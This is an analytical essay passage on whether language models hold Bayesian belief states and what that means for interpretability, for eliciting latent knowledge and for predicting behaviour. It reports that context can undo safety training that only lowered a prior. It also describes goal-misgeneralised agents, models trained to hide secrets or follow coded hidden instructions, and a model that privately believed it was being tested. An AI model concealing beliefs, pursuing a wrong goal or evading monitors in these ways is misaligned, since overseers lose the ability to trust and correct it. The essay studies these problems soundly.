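The data consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, is positive or negative with equal probability. Each of the other two, the children, matches the parent's sign with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, a network given one positive child should assign an 80% probability to a positive parent. A second positive child should raise this to 94%, and a negative one should return it to 50%. The data included three sets of tokens with no symbols in common, in which children matched the parent 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. For one set, training never required the network to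 infer the parent from both children.

The belief state for this missing case is easy to calculate. But Mohammadpour and Franke point out that an account of the ideal learner can't be used to predict what the network will do there, because training neither rewards the right answer nor penalises a wrong one. A network could learn every other belief state perfectly and still respond to this one at random.

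The networks generalised, though imperfectly. Across 45 networks with about 4,000 parameters each, the error on the missing inference was roughly ten times the overall error but still far below that of a random baseline. When both children agreed, the networks' outputs moved towards the correct sign but were underconfident.

The mechanism explains both the success and the shortfall. The networks represented the tokens of all three sets similarly, with one direction for sign, so what they learned about combining evidence in two sets carried over to the third. Attention averaged the two children, which preserved the direction of the evidence but not the amount. The amount came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Activations were smaller after two children than after one, so this step amplified them more. In the set with the missing inference,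 the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the amplification was too weak.

Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activations along the direction for sign. This changed the forecasts for both the parent and the remaining child, and the two forecasts kept the relation that Bayes' rule requires. This is better evidence for the computation claim than a probe could provide. But they found the explanation after the result, and the exact size of the shortfall depended on many small misalignments that they had missed in their simpler geometric analysis. Someone who knew the mechanism beforehand could have predicted that the networks would generalise, but perhaps not how well.

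### Undoing a change of prior

If developers change a model's behaviour only by changing its prior, evidence in the prompt can reverse the change. Suppose further training lowers a network's prior for the 40% coin from one-half to one in 1,000. After seeing 18 more tails than heads, the network will assign that coin the higher probability. Lowering the prior to one in a million raises the required difference only to 35, because each tail multiplies the odds by the same factor.

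In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training lowers the prior probability of unwanted behaviour (its probability at the start of a conversation) but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so enough context that favours the behaviour can bring it back. In their small transformers, light further training mostly changed the prior, and larger networks needed more training before the suppression held.

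Their formula is better supported as a description of learning curves than as an account of the mechanism behind them. From the first 5% of a learning curve, it predicted the rest better than three alternatives did. But the alternatives, none of which assumes that the network is Bayesian, fitted whole curves about as well.

### Beliefs without goals

A pure predictor's beliefs determine its output, since the best forecast under log loss is the one the posterior implies. When a system chooses actions, what it does also depends on what it is trying to achieve.

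Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can infer about an agent's future choices from its past ones. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model, picks whatever it expects to work best, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps all of them, and B helps half. The AI will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The 40% who already had good blood pressure should respond as before, but the training data don't show how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure improved. Treatment A might therefore help from 40% to 100% of patients, and B from 20% to 80%.

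The AI will choose treatment A if its model puts the rates at 80% for A and 20% for B, but treatment B if its model puts them at 40% for A and 80% for B. Both models fit everything that happened in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

In this simple case, Theorem 1 of the paper says that an observer can rule out B exactly when the worst possible result for A is better than the best possible result for B:

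P_A(good pressure, helped) > P_B(good pressure, helped) + 1 − P(good pressure)

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If 90% of the training patients had good blood pressure and patients responded at the same rates, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. Behaviour is easier to predict when the new situation was common in training. Another theorem shows that if an AI knows some part of its environment has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule anything out, however much past behaviour they have seen.

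Reading the AI's internal model might not reveal which of the two causal models it would apply, because a belief state keeps only the distinctions that help to predict the training data, and both causal models predict those data equally well. A language model would have a reason to represent the difference if its training text included reports on patients who took both drugs.

Even a complete account of the AI's beliefs would not be enough to predict its choices. Suppose researchers learn that it expects A to help 80% of the new patients and B only 20%. If its goal is to help patients, it will choose A. But if A was both more effective and cheaper throughout training, an AI that cared only about cost would have made the same choices there. If B is cheaper at the new hospital, that AI will choose B even though it expects A to help four times as many patients.

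Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that training includes. Their lemma covers any training method that might produce any agent that performs as well as possible in those situations. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that requires very different behaviour elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. The lemma shows only that such an agent is possible, and the same limit applies to the impossibility theorem for eliciting latent knowledge, which is a special case of the lemma.

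The more an observer knows about an AI's goal, the more tightly they can limit what it might prefer. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as healthy. If the two matched perfectly, an observer could be sure that the AI doesn't rate A more than 40 percentage points below B. With a 90% match, the limit is 64 points. If the observer doesn't know how the two notions are related, the limit is 100 points, which rules out no possible gap between the ratings.

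In language models, some of what looks like a goal may be a belief. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model infers what sort of character is speaking, its posterior over characters would include what each one wants, and a probe might read that like any other belief about the source. Goals that reward training creates might not take this form.

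## What would be lost if the conjecture is false?

Researchers would lose most of the help that belief states offer in eliciting latent knowledge and predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They would keep any tool they have tested against known answers, since it works whether or not the theory explains why. How much they would lose depends on how the conjecture fails.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose a language model reads several reports about whether a bridge is closed. If the conjecture holds, the model's activations contain a probability that the bridge is closed, and the model uses that same probability in all its later predictions about traffic, buses and complaints.

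The model might instead predict well from many local heuristics, with no single state connecting them. For example, one heuristic could raise the chance of the word "closed" after "roadworks", and another could predict complaints in any text about queues.

Or the model might have a single state that predicts well but can't be read as probabilities for hidden facts, like the states Riechers and colleagues found for their quantum and post-quantum processes.

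The state could also give probabilities that are systematically wrong. If the model counted every report twice, one report of a closure from a witness who is right 80% of the time would raise the model's probability of a closure from 50% to 94%, when it should rise only to 80%. The attention step that Piotrowski and colleagues studied overcounts repeated evidence in a similar way, and Potash found persistent inconsistencies in some models' stated probabilities.

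Finally, pretraining could build a belief state that later training disrupts. Reinforcement learning does little to preserve probabilities that a model doesn't use to produce high-scoring answers.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The strongest evidence for local heuristics comes from a model of planetary motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

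In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position follows from a state made up of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. To test whether the transformer had learned to organise orbits by this state, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each labelling 100 examples with a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer relied on Newton's state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

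The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the transformer's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state.

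This test is harsh because even a perfect predictor could not calculate the force from the positions. The force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit because the star is so much heavier. Two further tests avoid this problem. For the planets of our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces to cancel the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose masses can both be inferred from their motion. The search then gave m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

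Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues bears more directly on the argument from low loss. A walker moves along a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. Positions 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens, but the walker can take two steps right in a row only from position 3, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two positions. When they fine-tuned several kinds of network on random labels for the positions, the networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next tokens.

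They found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Pretraining on 20 million games didn't help a transformer tell boards apart on new tasks. The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), while one that started from random weights scored 0.84.

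These results are weaker evidence against belief states than they appear, because the argument from low loss applies only to networks that predict nearly perfectly. Vafa and colleagues report how often each network's top prediction was a legal move. On the line, a network could score 100% by always predicting a pause. In Othello, the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. The fine-tuning test also measures what a network readily learns next, so a network could fail it even if its activations encode the state.

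### A reply from Kepler

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result partly to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. In the trained transformer, Liu and colleagues' linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. That is accurate enough for rough positions but not for the precise distances that gravity depends on.

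Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates themselves, and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed star. What the networks represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² for the force |
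|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, which is all Newton's method needs. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. The Keplerian network was more accurate because fitting many points makes its predictions less sensitive to noise.

In these simulations, a planet's elliptical orbit and its current position on that orbit determine all its future positions. The Keplerian network may therefore have a good predictive state in variables that Vafa and colleagues weren't looking for. That would count against the human-variables claim but not the encoding claim. However, Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so they did not establish that the networks use these variables or would pass the fine-tuning test.

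Newer work shows that a probe can succeed even when the network's dynamics are wrong. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that learn a compressed state of their surroundings and a rule for how each action changes it. In one simulation, they gave a planner the exact state and added errors only to the rule. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

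They then tested three leading designs on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. None learned a rule that faithfully matched the real dynamics, though two could still earn high rewards. In one of these, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained to predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned rule alone. Performance dropped sharply on the two tasks where the rule was worst, so the other parts had been compensating for it. These systems learn to control things rather than to predict text, but the result shows that good performance doesn't require a coherent internal model.

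### What capable agents must contain

A theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide range of long-term goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 30% of the time. The agent will press it 100 times, but first it has to pull one of two levers. With lever A, it succeeds if the light comes on at most k times. With lever B, it succeeds if the light comes on more than k times. A capable agent will pull B when k is 20 and A when k is 40. An observer can vary k to find where the choice switches, which will be near 30.

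Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the light, with δ = 0.1, this is about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any such model.

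The theorem doesn't rule out local heuristics. An observer recovers the model from the agent's choices taken together, so any collection of heuristics that chooses well enough counts as containing a model, even if no part of the network stores one. The theorem also doesn't show that agents have posteriors, because it assumes that the agent always sees the full state of its environment and so has nothing hidden to form beliefs about. Richens and colleagues explicitly leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables.

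*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and that act partly at random. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing at all, so it doesn't establish that agents have belief states. After the first choice, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it meets the goal. It needs to know the odds but not where it is. Cifuentes points out that it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, it might not need to know the environment at all.

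### What each failure would cost

The table shows how each failure would affect the four hopes for a deployed model, taking each hope in the form that relies on Bayesian internals. "Weakened" means the hope could still succeed in some cases or with less certainty.

| Failure | Finding beliefs with probes | Telling beliefs from outputs | Eliciting latent knowledge | Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
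|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local heuristics | Weakened | Weakened | Lost | Lost |
| A state without probabilities | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Untouched |
| Systematic errors | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Weakened |
| Damage from later training | Lost | Lost | Weakened | Lost |

If the network used local heuristics, probes could still find facts that individual heuristics represent. But researchers could no longer use the theory to work out what shape to look for, and two probes for the same fact could disagree without either being wrong. A mismatch between a probe and the network's answer might mean only that different heuristics had produced them. Eliciting latent knowledge would suffer more because the plan is to score a reporter against a single posterior. If one part of the SmartVault's predictor represented the diamond as present and another represented it as gone, there would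 be no definite honest answer to reward. Researchers also couldn't use the network's prior to calculate its response to an unfamiliar input, since heuristics that agree on ordinary text may disagree elsewhere.

A state without probabilities would still allow forecasts on unfamiliar inputs, because the same update rule applies. A linear read-out could also give the probability of any future text. Researchers could learn how likely the next traffic report is to mention a closure, but not how likely the bridge is to be closed. They could compare a model's answers with these forecasts, but this would be a weaker test of sincerity. For the diamond, they would have to ask about a decisive future observation, such as a jeweller's report, and hope that no robber could fake it.

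Systematic errors would make probes harder to check. A researcher who expected a reading of 80% after one witness would reject a probe that correctly read the model's belief as 94%. Comparing beliefs with outputs doesn't require accurate beliefs, however. A model that believes 94% and writes "almost certainly closed" is sincere, even if it should believe 80%. An honest reporter would pass on the model's mistakes, so its answers would be less useful. When predicting the model's behaviour, researchers could allow for a simple error such as double counting, but not for errors that change unpredictably.

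If later training broke up the belief state, researchers could still study a copy of the model from before that training. A system like the SmartVault could also use a predictor that never went through such training, which would save part of the plan for eliciting latent knowledge. But the deployed model might not share the copy's beliefs. If its answer disagreed with the copy's belief, the answer might be insincere, or the later training might have changed what the model believes.

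The experiments on Mess3 and similar processes stopped at pretraining, so the evidence on this last failure is indirect. In the flight-recommendation experiment, the model trained on users' choices hardly used the belief that probes could read from it. But probes had found no such belief before that training, so the training can't have broken it up.

### Turning activations into text

Many useful methods don't rely on the conjecture. Anyone can check whether a model's stated probabilities agree with each other. Training censored models on unrelated examples of honesty made them reveal facts they had concealed, and this required no theory of their activations. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers a model of an agent's environment using only the agent's choices. In a test environment with 20 states, the recovered model was accurate on average even when the agent failed completely at some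 goals.

Researchers have also built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. Each copy, called an oracle, receives a prompt with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to its residual stream at those positions. The training set contains about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the recorded activations.

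They tested the oracles on models with known secrets. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that never looked inside the model did better than the oracle. It had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

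Success on such tests can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. Planting secrets that appear nowhere in the text helps only partly, because an oracle could still reconstruct the model's hints and guess the secret word from them.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether activation oracles gain anything from their training. They stored 26 million activations with the text around each one, and let a language model search this collection for activations similar to the one being studied. With no special training, their system beat activation oracles at finding the main ideas in a passage and at uncovering secrets. They conclude that trained tools don't yet reveal more than a search of their training data could.

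Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are trained differently, without labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The two succeed if the rebuilt activation matches the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate test on an intentionally misaligned model, AI auditors with the tool did better than those using other methods.

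However, this training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two models could in principle use "the diamond is safe" as a code for something else, if the second model decoded it correctly. But both begin as copies of the original language model, so they should tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. A more likely problem is a false detail that doesn't affect the rebuilt activation, because training wouldn't penalise it.

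Simpler tools are improving too. The J++ lens uses a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts a model represents there. In preliminary tests by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*), it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the lens did.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (3 December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

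None of these tools replaces a readable posterior. They produce descriptions rather than probabilities, and they don't show whether a model believes what a description mentions or is only representing someone else's view. Tests with known secrets also leave out the hardest case in eliciting latent knowledge, where no person knows the answer. An oracle trained on answers that people can check might be a human simulator.

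### Training for the posterior directly

If ordinary training doesn't produce a posterior, developers could try to train for one. In the flight experiment, a model trained on an exact Bayesian calculator's recommendations used its beliefs much more than the model trained on users' choices. But that method needs a calculator that can compute the right posterior, and nobody has one for most real questions.

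In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities and not pursue goals of its own. Potash describes its two main parts as an Explainer, which proposes explanations of the data, and a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, including those explanations. The system can answer a question directly or average the answers that follow from many explanations, weighted by each explanation's probability.

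The training objective penalises the Predictor when its probabilities for explanations are inconsistent. This could work without anyone supplying the posterior. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time, coin B lands heads 40% of the time, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing coin A and getting heads is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The Predictor can also calculate this as the overall probability of heads, 0.6, times the probability of coin A given heads. If it assigns 1/2 to that last probability, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.4. The two results match only if it assigns the correct posterior, 2/3.

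A Predictor's probabilities can be consistent even if its beliefs are wrong. One that thought coin A always lands heads and coin B lands heads 20% of the time would also forecast 60% heads on the first flip. More flips of the same coin would expose this mistake, but an error that didn't affect the data would remain.

According to Potash, the full objective has the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum. Such a guarantee assumes that training gets close to the minimum, including on statements unlike those in the training data. A network can have very low average loss and still be badly wrong in rare cases, as the example of 20 heads in a row showed. The posterior also depends on the prior, so reaching the minimum doesn't help if the prior rules out the true explanation.

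The 2025 paper is a proposal rather than a finished system. Potash's October 2026 tests used ordinary models without the proposed training, so they measure the starting point, not what the plan would achieve.

Averaging over a sample of explanations can miss rare but dangerous ones. If the Explainer proposes explanations in proportion to their probability, one with a probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. The perfectly faked diamond theft was one of these improbable explanations. The Explainer would need to search for rare but dangerous possibilities deliberately, and the system would then have to correct for proposing them too often.

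A deeper objection is that the plan doesn't avoid the central difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge. Like a human simulator, the Predictor might learn to give the probability that a well-informed person would think the diamond is present. Those probabilities can also be consistent with each other and with everything people have recorded, so the penalty might not correct the mistake.

A system without goals can still cause harm, depending on how people use it. Anyone could build a planning search like the SmartVault's around Scientist AI. The search would favour plans that exploit errors in Scientist AI's probabilities, even if those errors were rare on ordinary questions.
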